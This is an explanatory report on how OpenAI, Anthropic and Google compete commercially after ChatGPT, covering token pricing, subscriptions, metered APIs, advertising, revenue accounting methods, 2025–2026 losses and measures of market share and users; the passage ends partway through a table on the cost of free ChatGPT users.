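# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competed commercially after ChatGPT

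## The three companies and the ways an AI model earns money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They became direct commercial rivals after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in conversation. All three now sell access to large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They differ in whom they sell to, what they charge for, and whether they own the computers that run their models.

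### Starting positions in November 2022

OpenAI was a research organisation that had been selling access to its models for two years. It began in 2015 with money from Elon Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, among others, and by 2020 had both a nonprofit and a for-profit arm (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). Its first product, released in June 2020, let outside programmers build on its language models. OpenAI (2020) presented the sale as a way to pay for research. It also said the models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used them if it had given them away. In September 2020 OpenAI agreed to license its model GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which built its systems on Microsoft's supercomputers, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Tests Commercial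 Version of Its AI Language System*.

At its launch, ChatGPT looked like an experiment, not the start of a mass-market business. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview" to collect users' feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "early demo of what's possible", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

Anthropic had no product on sale. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 (Silicon Republic, *There's a new ChatGPT rival in town and its name is Claude*), and some of its team had worked on GPT-3. Anthropic (2021) described itself as an "AI safety and research company" when it raised its first $124 million. When it raised another $580 million in April 2022, it had around 40 staff, and its announcement described research plans but mentioned no customers. Dario Amodei, its co-founder and chief executive, later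 told Fortune that the founders had no idea how or when the company would make money.

Anthropic finished training its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*. NDTV reported that Amodei has since said Anthropic held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race, though this motive rests on his own account. Anthropic first made Claude generally available on 14 March 2023, after a closed trial with a few companies, including the productivity-software maker Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora.

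Google's researchers had invented the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, credited that work with making possible the "inflection point" that AI reached at the end of 2022. Google had also owned the London laboratory DeepMind since 2014. But online advertising brought in more than 80% of Alphabet's revenue, much of it from advertisements beside search results, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2022, its annual report to US regulators. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to look through a page of links and advertisements. Google therefore had to consider how much search advertising revenue a chatbot might take away, a problem that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had. By early February 2023, it planned to put language models into Search, its Workspace office software and tools for programmers,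 according to the summary in MarketBeat's *Alphabet Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*.

The lead has changed hands several times, as Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described in the spring of 2026. OpenAI stayed ahead until the autumn of 2025 because of ChatGPT's early start. Google then recovered, as its Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's and it took consumer market share from ChatGPT. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from companies, after its programming tool Claude Code became popular. Axios also found that OpenAI was rapidly closing the gap in programming with its rival tool, Codex. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and that it struggled relative to OpenAI. The measure of who was ahead changed at almost every step. Google's recovery was in model quality and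 the consumer market, while Anthropic's rise was in sales to companies, so two of the firms could be gaining at once.

### Training, inference, tokens and the API

A language model goes through two kinds of computing, and they cost money in different ways.

Training is the process of making a model, and the developer has to pay for it before the model earns anything. A model consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces. The developer runs text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model becomes good at predicting how a text continues. A shorter stage, called fine-tuning, follows. In one common method, people rank the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights again to favour the kind they prefer. FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US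 competition and consumer protection agency, notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is the small piece of text in which model use is measured and priced. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so Llama 3's training text was equivalent to roughly 112 million novels. The report also cites Amodei's estimate of April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

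Inference means using the finished model. For each request, specialised chips run the text through the model's weights and produce an answer one token at a time. A 300-word reply is about 400 tokens, and each requires new computation. Reading a long document or writing a long answer costs more than reading or writing a short one. A coding agent, a model that reads, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision, can use a great many tokens on a single instruction.

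An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the developer bills the customer for them. The customer never receives the model's weights. FTC staff noted in January 2025 that none of the companies they studied, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let the public download its flagship model. This arrangement lets the developer charge for every use and cut off customers who misuse the model, but the developer also has to pay for the computing.

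### One request and the payments behind it

In early 2023, for example, Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, gave paying subscribers a chatbot called My AI that ran on OpenAI's technology, as Fortune (2023) reported. If a subscriber asks it for a birthday message, Snap's software sends the text to OpenAI through the API. OpenAI's system splits the text into tokens and runs them through the model on chips in a Microsoft data centre. The answer returns the same way and appears in the app a few seconds later.

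The subscriber pays Snap a fixed monthly fee. Under the usual API terms, Snap pays OpenAI for the tokens in the question and the answer. OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft pays for buildings, electricity, cooling and chips. Nvidia designs many of the chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them.

Someone who opens ChatGPT directly removes one link from this chain, because OpenAI then owns the app as well as the model. The other two companies are arranged differently again:

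| Layer | My AI in Snapchat, 2023 | Claude | AI answers in Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Snap | Anthropic, or a customer's own software | Google |
| Model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Data centre | Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Google |

Google is the only one of the three that owns every layer, and it designs some of its own AI chips. When someone asks Google's search engine a question, most of the payments in the Snapchat example become transfers within Google. OpenAI and Anthropic pay large sums to outside companies. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, the direct cost of serving its customers, went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relied on leaked accounts verified by the Financial Times. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value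 of intelligence* that the company had relied on a single computing provider three years earlier and now used several.

### Four sources of income

With a **subscription**, a person pays a fixed amount each month, or an employer pays a fixed amount for each member of staff. The income is predictable, but the developer bears the cost of heavy use. In a hypothetical case, a plan costs $20 a month and an average request costs the developer one cent. A subscriber who sends 500 requests a month costs $5 to serve, which leaves the developer $15. A subscriber who sends 3,000 costs $30, so the developer loses $10. Developers can protect themselves with usage limits or more expensive plans for heavy users.

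**Metered usage.** Customers pay according to how much they use the model, usually counted in tokens. This shifts the risk of heavy use to the customer, whose bill roughly doubles if its use doubles. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies paying this way, according to the prospectus for its public share sale (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Most of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and Rolfes, an interviewee in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, cautioned that outsiders could not tell whether such revenue would last. Customers also complain that metered bills are hard to budget for. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) was describing "sticker shock" among American companies, and Altman had called concern about AI costs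 "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic has responded in part by combining the two systems in multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend.

**Advertising.** The user pays nothing and an advertiser pays to appear beside the answer. Google made its fortune this way long before ChatGPT. OpenAI turned to advertising in January 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reports that Friar defended the move by saying the company's mission was to benefit humanity, not only people "who can pay". Friar has also made a more commercial argument, that people often come to ChatGPT when they are about to buy something or book a trip, and that a relevant offer is worth most at that moment. Advertising income depends on what users might buy, not on how much computing they use, so a student who works through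 a long set of homework problems may cost a lot to serve and interest few advertisers.

**Higher sales of an existing product.** A company can add AI to something it already sells and earn money through a higher price, more customers or fewer cancellations. This is called bundling, and it suits Google, which can add AI to its search engine, office suite and cloud business. Microsoft took the same approach when it licensed GPT-3. The income from bundling is hard to isolate. If an office suite gains customers in the year it adds an AI assistant, the accounts do not show how many came for the assistant.

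### Costs that rise with use

Ordinary software is expensive to write but very cheap to copy. Once a company has finished a word processor, the ten-millionth customer adds almost nothing to its costs, which is why successful software firms have earned such high profits. AI models are also expensive to make, but every answer adds a further cost, including answers to free users. When a chatbot's audience doubles, its inference bill roughly doubles too, even if the company earns no more per person.

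The cost of serving customers has quickly fallen as a share of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn's account of the prospectus. That was 135% more than a year earlier, but revenue had grown about fourteenfold. Together with the revenue totals in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), these figures imply that serving customers took nearly nine tenths of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 15% a year later. At 15%, a developer's finances look much more like an ordinary software company's than the usual description of the industry suggests.

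Anthropic spent more on research than on serving customers. In the same six months, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, four times the cost of serving the current ones. This spending rises when the company decides to train a bigger model or run more experiments, regardless of how many requests customers send, and a company whose rivals keep improving their models cannot easily stop. Anthropic's own measure, revenue divided by the cost of computing, was below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and about 2.1 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully. The ratio could fall again if competition forces down the price of tokens, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus.

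Timing complicates the distinction between the two bills, because a developer must reserve computing capacity years ahead, often under contracts it cannot cancel. If demand falls short, it still pays for idle machines, and if demand exceeds capacity, it cannot serve all its customers. Friar argues that OpenAI has mostly had too little capacity and would have earned more revenue with more of it. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue grew about tenfold. Three yearly figures are not enough to show whether capacity drove revenue or the reverse, since both would also have risen if OpenAI had spent its growing income on more computing.

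### Three approaches

AI companies combine these four sources of income into three broad types of business. A **consumer product** is an app that people open specifically to use the model, paid for by subscriptions and, increasingly, advertising. ChatGPT is the leading example. **Ecosystem integration** puts the model inside products people already use, so the company doesn't have to build an audience from scratch. Google is in the best position to do this. **Developer tooling** provides APIs and coding agents to programmers and their employers, mostly billed by usage, and makes up most of Anthropic's business.

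All three companies use all three approaches, in different proportions. OpenAI sold an API for more than two years before it had a consumer app, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* describes a plan to combine a consumer bundle with an API business. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) offered a chat window and an API on the same day, and Notion, a launch customer, used Claude in a writing tool that people already had. Google sells programmers access to its models and also puts them into Search.

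## How revenue, users and market share are counted

No single figure shows which of the three companies is ahead, because they earn money in different ways. In March 2026, OpenAI was on pace for $25 billion of revenue in the year and Anthropic for $19 billion, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip*. But Anthropic received over 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, according to the same article.

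### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue is the sales a company books in a period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $240 in December for a year's subscription, the company books $20 that month and the rest as it delivers the service. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is an informal measure that scales recent sales up to a full year. Companies can project it from a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

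Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplying a month's subscription income by 12, and adding the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). For example, a company with $600 million of metered sales in 28 days and $100 million of monthly subscriptions would get $7.8 billion plus $1.2 billion, or $9 billion.

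Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Its recognised revenue for 2025 was about half that, at $4.585 billion, according to its prospectus (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The figures are compatible because sales grew so much during the year. Anthropic's filings imply quarterly revenue of about $0.38 billion, $0.79 billion, $1.38 billion and $2.04 billion. Four times the last quarter is $8.2 billion, and higher sales in December than in October would account for the remaining gap.

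The $9 billion figure was also a poor estimate of the following year's revenue, this time because it was too low. If sales had stayed at their December level, Anthropic's revenue would have been $9 billion in all of 2026, but it booked $16.3 billion in the first six months.

The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its recognised revenue, which affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Its recognised revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). OpenAI was 2.9 times Anthropic's size by recognised revenue for 2025, but 2.2 times by run rate at the end of that year.

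A run rate projected from a very short period can mislead badly. In early December 2026 Friar said that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached an annualised $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, a peak day for American online shopping. The figure had been $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), and $1 billion in late August, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). An annualised $3 billion is about $8.2 million a day, and $2 billion is about $5.5 million. If OpenAI projected the new figure from Cyber Monday alone, as the timing suggests, an extra $2.7 million of advertising on one day added $1 billion to the annualised total. The rise from August to mid-November is better evidence of growth because it doesn't depend on a single shopping day.

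### Gross and net accounting for cloud resale

Both companies also sell through cloud providers, which keep a share of the price. This is called cloud resale, and there are two ways to book it. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude on Amazon's platform and Amazon keeps $16. Under gross accounting, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. Under net accounting, it books $84 of revenue, which leaves the same profit.

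Under US accounting rules, the "principal" in a sale books the full price. The principal is the company that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, so it books the full price. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, so OpenAI books only what Microsoft passes on. Mills (2026) consulted the accounting professor Francine McKenna and reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both companies comply with the rules.

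In 2025, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, or 47% of its revenue, went through Amazon and Google, which kept about $351 million in fees. These numbers come from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters obtained, as recounted by 龙 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by 8%, from $4.585 billion to about $4.23 billion.

Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had told investors and staff that gross accounting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting standards and booked the full amount because it was the principal. OpenAI's claim is wrong for 2025, when the fees came to a third of a billion dollars, but plausible for the annualised figures of mid-2026. Anthropic had reached a run rate of $47 billion by late May, and if fees were still 8% of revenue,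 they would be about $3.6 billion a year.

When Microsoft sold a dollar's worth of OpenAI's models, OpenAI received and booked roughly 20 cents, according to Patience. Anthropic books the whole dollar on a comparable sale, and would still book 84 cents under net accounting. Most of the difference therefore comes from OpenAI's smaller share of the sale rather than from the accounting method.

Even allowing for these differences in counting, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic booked $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. If all of Anthropic's sales had gone through a cloud provider that kept 16%, Anthropic would still have had $14.2 billion left.

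### Revenue and losses in 2026

Anthropic had to publish accounts to sell shares to the public. Companies face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus, and auditors must check the annual accounts in it, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the US securities regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The third-quarter results, which Anthropic added on 2 November, are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). OpenAI is still privately held, and its results have reached the public mainly through leaks of what it tells investors.

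Leaked revenue figures for Anthropic turned out to be accurate. In August the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, put the company's second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anthropic's filing later showed $11.555 billion. An earlier leaked figure of $4.8 billion for the first quarter was within 2% of the filed one. This gives some reason to trust leaked quarterly revenue for OpenAI as well, though nobody can yet check it against a public filing.

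Losses are harder to compare because the companies and the press use three different measures. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. The adjusted operating result leaves out some of those costs, mainly the shares a company gives its staff as pay. The net result also includes financing and changes in the value of financial contracts.

| Period | Company | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result | Status |
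|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | $13.07bn | about −$21bn | – | Audited, leaked |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $4.59bn | below −$8bn | – | Revenue filed; loss from leaked draft filing |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | OpenAI | $5.7bn | −$9.3bn | about −$7.0bn | Leaked shareholder documents |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Anthropic | $4.73bn | about −$1.7bn | about −$0.6bn | Filed, unaudited |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | OpenAI | $6.7bn | – | −$10.1bn | Unnamed sources and leaked documents |
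| Apr–Jun 2026 | Anthropic | $11.56bn | +$0.97bn | about +$2.2bn | Filed, unaudited |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | OpenAI | $10.0bn | −$13.5bn | −$10.9bn | Unnamed sources and leaked documents |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Anthropic | $16.96bn | −$0.57bn | about +$2.5bn | Filed, unaudited |

*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) reports OpenAI's first-quarter results, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports its later revenue and adjusted losses. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the full third-quarter loss as $13.5 billion. This matches the adjusted loss plus the $2.6 billion in share-based pay reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted results are calculated from the profit margins in its filings, and its first-quarter figures are calculated by subtracting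 the second quarter from the half-year.

Headlines that compare OpenAI's first-quarter loss of $9.3 billion with its widely quoted third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion understate how much the loss grew, because only the first figure includes pay in shares. The loss seems to have grown by $1.6 billion, but with pay in shares included in both quarters, it grew by $4.2 billion, about as much as revenue did. OpenAI's adjusted loss did shrink relative to revenue, from 150% in the second quarter to 109% in the third.

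Anthropic attributed its return to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and to $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and contract discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

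The net losses are far larger and are a poor measure of how either business is performing. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the company. When the company becomes more valuable, the right to those shares also becomes more valuable, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss for the company even though no cash leaves the business. OpenAI's net loss in the first quarter, over $21.3 billion, included about $12.4 billion of similar charges.

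Cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash it takes in, can differ widely from its operating loss. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). That was well under half its operating loss. Part of the difference is pay in shares, which uses no cash. OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn for the whole year has since risen from $25 billion to $45 billion.

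### OpenAI's run rate in the autumn of 2026

Published figures for OpenAI's run rate in late November differed by about $20 billion. According to Forlini, the Wall Street Journal reported roughly $50 billion for the end of the month, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. On 26 November, a newsletter by Parekh (2026) in *AI* compared Anthropic's $81 billion with the roughly $70 billion that OpenAI was "headed to".

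The $70 billion figure for OpenAI first appeared in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, as an estimate for September. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported a figure of nearly $50 billion for the same month. Mills then explained that the difference came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, which counts partner sales in full. Accounts conflict over who made the attempt. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, based on a remark by Friar that the run rate had grown 70% since the end of June. Dina (2026) compares these accounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

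On 9 October Bloomberg then reported the number as a forecast, saying that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Parekh's wording fits that forecast, but the $81 billion beside it is Anthropic's run rate on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate is a projection from sales already made.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue can be used to check the September figures. If the run rate grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. The midpoint is roughly $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI gave investors the same figure for its July to September revenue. The same growth to $70 billion would imply about $14 billion for the quarter, so the $50 billion run rate is the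 one that fits revenue as OpenAI books it.

A fair comparison for the autumn would put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion and Anthropic's at about $75 billion, after subtracting cloud fees at the 2025 rate. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI has declined to say how it calculates its run rate. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage, which would make its formula similar to Anthropic's.

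### Why Google has no comparable figure

Google's AI revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's because much of it comes from AI bundled into other products. Its parent company, Alphabet, counts advertising beside AI answers as search revenue. It reports office software, data storage and Gemini API sales together under Google Cloud. More detailed accounts would show how much the API earns, but not how much AI adds to search revenue.

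Google Cloud's revenue also includes money from competitors. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google Cloud, according to Rijo. Google also earns a fee when customers buy Claude through its platform. Growth in Google Cloud can reflect demand for Claude as well as for Google's own models.

### Four measures of business share

Claims about who leads among business customers usually rest on one of four measures.

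The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates each developer's share of API spending. This measure gives most weight to companies that build software on a model and use it heavily. It leaves out subscriptions for office staff, an important part of OpenAI's sales to companies. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if others believe Anthropic is ahead. Its estimates may be right, but they need support from sources without that interest.

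Ramp, which supplies companies with payment cards and spending software, uses its customers' payments to measure what share of them pay each AI developer. It counts each firm once, however much the firm spends. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 龙, but either would count the same as a firm with a single subscription. Ramp's customers are also not a cross-section of all businesses, and a firm that buys Claude through Amazon or gets Gemini with its office software may appear only as a customer of Amazon or Google.

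Ramp's data also show each company's share of first purchases, which is the source of Anthropic's 73% in March 2026. OpenAI had led 60 to 40 in early December 2025, and the split was even about ten weeks before the March figure. This share changes quickly because it excludes existing customers. Here it was an early sign of a wider change, as Anthropic's total revenue passed OpenAI's in the following quarter. But a run of large first orders could move the share without any change in how many firms choose each supplier.

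Surveys ask firms which products they use. The answers can include free accounts and small trials. A firm can also name more than one product, so the shares often add up to more than 100%. Firms commonly use more than one, and executives at several Fortune 500 companies told Axios that they did not yet want to settle on one model.

A made-up market of 100 firms shows how much the measures can differ. Fifty firms pay company X $2,000 a month each for staff subscriptions, and ten of them spend another $5,000 each on its API. Twenty other firms pay company Y $10,000 a month each for its API. One of X's subscribers and one of Y's API customers are new this month. In a survey, 80 of the 100 firms say their staff use X, often through free accounts, and 30 say their staff use Y.

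| Measure | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of API spending | 20% | 80% |
| Share of firms that pay | 50% | 20% |
| Share of first-time buyers' spending | 17% | 83% |
| Share of surveyed firms that use the product | 80% | 30% |

X can truthfully claim to be the most widely used AI supplier in business, and Y can claim to lead in business spending on AI models. Each company won one new customer, but Y received 83% of first-time spending.

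Other data cover even narrower groups. Reports in early December 2026 that Google's new Neon model was gaining market share used data from OpenRouter, a service that sends programmers' requests to models from many developers. Its figures exclude everyone who buys directly from a developer and people who use Gemini in Google's own products.

### Weekly users, monthly users and web visits

User counts, like revenue figures, depend on the length of the period measured. A weekly active user is someone who used a product at least once in seven days, and a monthly active user is someone who used it at least once in about 30 days. Companies mostly count accounts or devices, so one person can be counted twice.

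During 2025 OpenAI announced weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google announced monthly users for its Gemini app. A monthly count can never be lower than a weekly count for the same product, so comparing the two figures directly favoured Google. Suppose 100 people use one chatbot every day, while 240 people use another once a month each, spread evenly over four weeks. The first has 100 users by either measure, and the second has 60 weekly users and 240 monthly users. The second has more monthly users, even though the first has more weekly users and handles more than ten times as many conversations.

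Companies also have to decide what counts as use. Someone who opens the Gemini app has chosen to use a chatbot, while someone who sees an AI answer above Google's search results may only have wanted a web page. Counting both as AI users produces a much larger number, which mostly reflects the size of Google's search audience.

Web traffic figures count visits, so one person who returns ten times adds ten visits. They are usually an outside firm's estimates from a sample of internet users. Traffic figures for a chatbot's website exclude use through its phone app, coding agents and the API. For example, requests to OpenAI's model through Snapchat's My AI did not add to ChatGPT's visits or user count.

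A large audience also does not mean a large income. OpenAI has the most popular chatbot among consumers but loses money on them because it subsidises the tokens they use, according to Axios. According to Rijo, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the 12 months to September 2026, which adds up to at least $2.5 billion. A chatbot company would need more than ten million people paying $20 a month to earn that much in a year.

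## Consumer assistants: subscriptions, free users and advertising

ChatGPT has far more users than any other AI app, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI first sold a single subscription, then a range of plans, and introduced advertising in February 2026.

### From a free preview to a range of plans

ChatGPT had a million users after five days, about 57 million after a month and 100 million after two months, according to Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*. In February 2023 OpenAI kept the free version and introduced ChatGPT Plus, which gave subscribers faster answers and access at busy times for $20 a month.

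OpenAI later added a $200 plan for heavy users and separate plans for employers and schools. It also went down in price. In August 2025 it tried out a plan called Go in India at 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50, as Willison (2026), in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, recounts. Go reached the United States in January 2026 at $8. The American plans then looked like this:

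| Plan | Monthly price | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes, from February 2026 |
| Go | $8 | Yes, from February 2026 |
| Plus | $20 | No |
| Pro | $200 | No |
| Business, Enterprise, Education | Varies | No |

By late February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), so about one user in 18 was paying. PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today’s Top AI Platforms* put paid subscribers at roughly 15 million in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million users. If the two subscriber counts are comparable, the paying share nearly doubled in eight months. The cheaper ChatGPT Go plan spread to 171 countries in the same period, so many of the new subscribers probably pay much less than $20 a month.

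ChatGPT's audience has kept growing, though more slowly than OpenAI planned. The company hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It announced a billion active users on 31 July 2026, and CTV News cited American media reports that linked the delay to stronger competition. Two months later, OpenAI said it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

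### What keeps users, and how easily they can leave

Habit is the best-documented reason users stay with an assistant. Cohen and colleagues found that on a given day in December 2025, 43.5% of the people who used ChatGPT's phone app that month opened it, compared with 19.5% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. OpenAI has also said that six months after joining, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many types of work (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*). That comparison may overstate how much people's use grows, because those who found ChatGPT less useful may have left within six months. The remaining users would then send more messages on average even if nobody's habits had changed.

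Brand is harder to measure. The investor Mark Cuban told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT had done the best job of building one and that its sales showed it, but he was also using Gemini and Claude at the time.

Saved memory may matter more in the long run. ChatGPT can store what a user has told it, such as a job, a diet or a preferred writing style, and draw on it in later conversations. Someone who switches to another assistant has to explain all this again. Cohen and colleagues predict that this effort will grow as people build up longer histories, but they do not measure it.

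Users can still leave easily, because the main competitors have free versions and monthly subscribers can cancel. The average American user relies on two or three AI tools, according to PYMNTS. ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven phone apps fell from 89% to about 79% between May 2023 and December 2025, but its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. Its competitors grew faster, mostly without reducing ChatGPT's audience.

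Customers who also use another app are a bigger problem for a company that sells advertising than for one that sells subscriptions. A person who still asks ChatGPT for help with emails but now asks Google about hotels and washing machines remains a weekly ChatGPT user, but is no longer worth much to advertisers on ChatGPT.

### Shopping and advertising

OpenAI tried shopping before advertising. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which lets people buy a product without leaving the conversation, and it takes a commission on each sale. That autumn Fidji Simo, a former head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart who had run OpenAI's applications since August, said the shopping experience had to be excellent before the company considered advertising, according to Digiday's *How Black Friday and Cyber Monday could ‘fast track’ OpenAI’s ad plan*.

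Advertising followed within months. Simo announced the plan on 16 January 2026 in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and the test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the test works. When a user asks for recipes, for example, ChatGPT writes its answer, and a separate system compares the topic with the advertisements that companies have submitted. The system also takes into account the user's past chats and reactions to earlier advertisements. If several advertisements fit, it shows the most relevant, perhaps one for a grocery delivery service, below the answer with a "sponsored" label. The advertiser learns how many people saw or clicked the advertisement but cannot read the conversation.

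During the test, OpenAI kept advertisements away from accounts it believed belonged to under-18s, and from topics such as health and politics. Free users could turn advertising off if they accepted fewer messages a day. The reduction in messages is a rough measure of how much computing OpenAI considered the advertisements to be worth.

OpenAI at first asked each advertiser for at least $200,000, according to PYMNTS. In May it opened a self-service system to smaller businesses. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers and sold ads in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In most campaigns by then, advertisers paid for clicks or aimed for a result such as a purchase.

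There is little evidence on whether the advertisements work. OpenAI cited one online shop that earned three times what it spent. A few days earlier, according to MediaPost, advertising agencies had been saying on LinkedIn that they saw no results. OpenAI chose its own example and the agencies' posts are anecdotes, so neither is conclusive. Advertisers' spending has kept rising, which is some evidence that the advertisements work, but many companies will pay to try a new medium once.

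### What a free user costs

OpenAI has 900 million users, of whom 50 million pay $20 a month, for a total of $1 billion a month. Divided among the 850 million free users, that is about $1.18 a month to serve each one, before subtracting the cost of serving the subscribers.

OpenAI has since published a newer figure for users but not for subscribers, so the update needs an assumption about how many now pay:

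| Users | Subscribers and price | Payments a month | Per free user |
|---|---|---|---|
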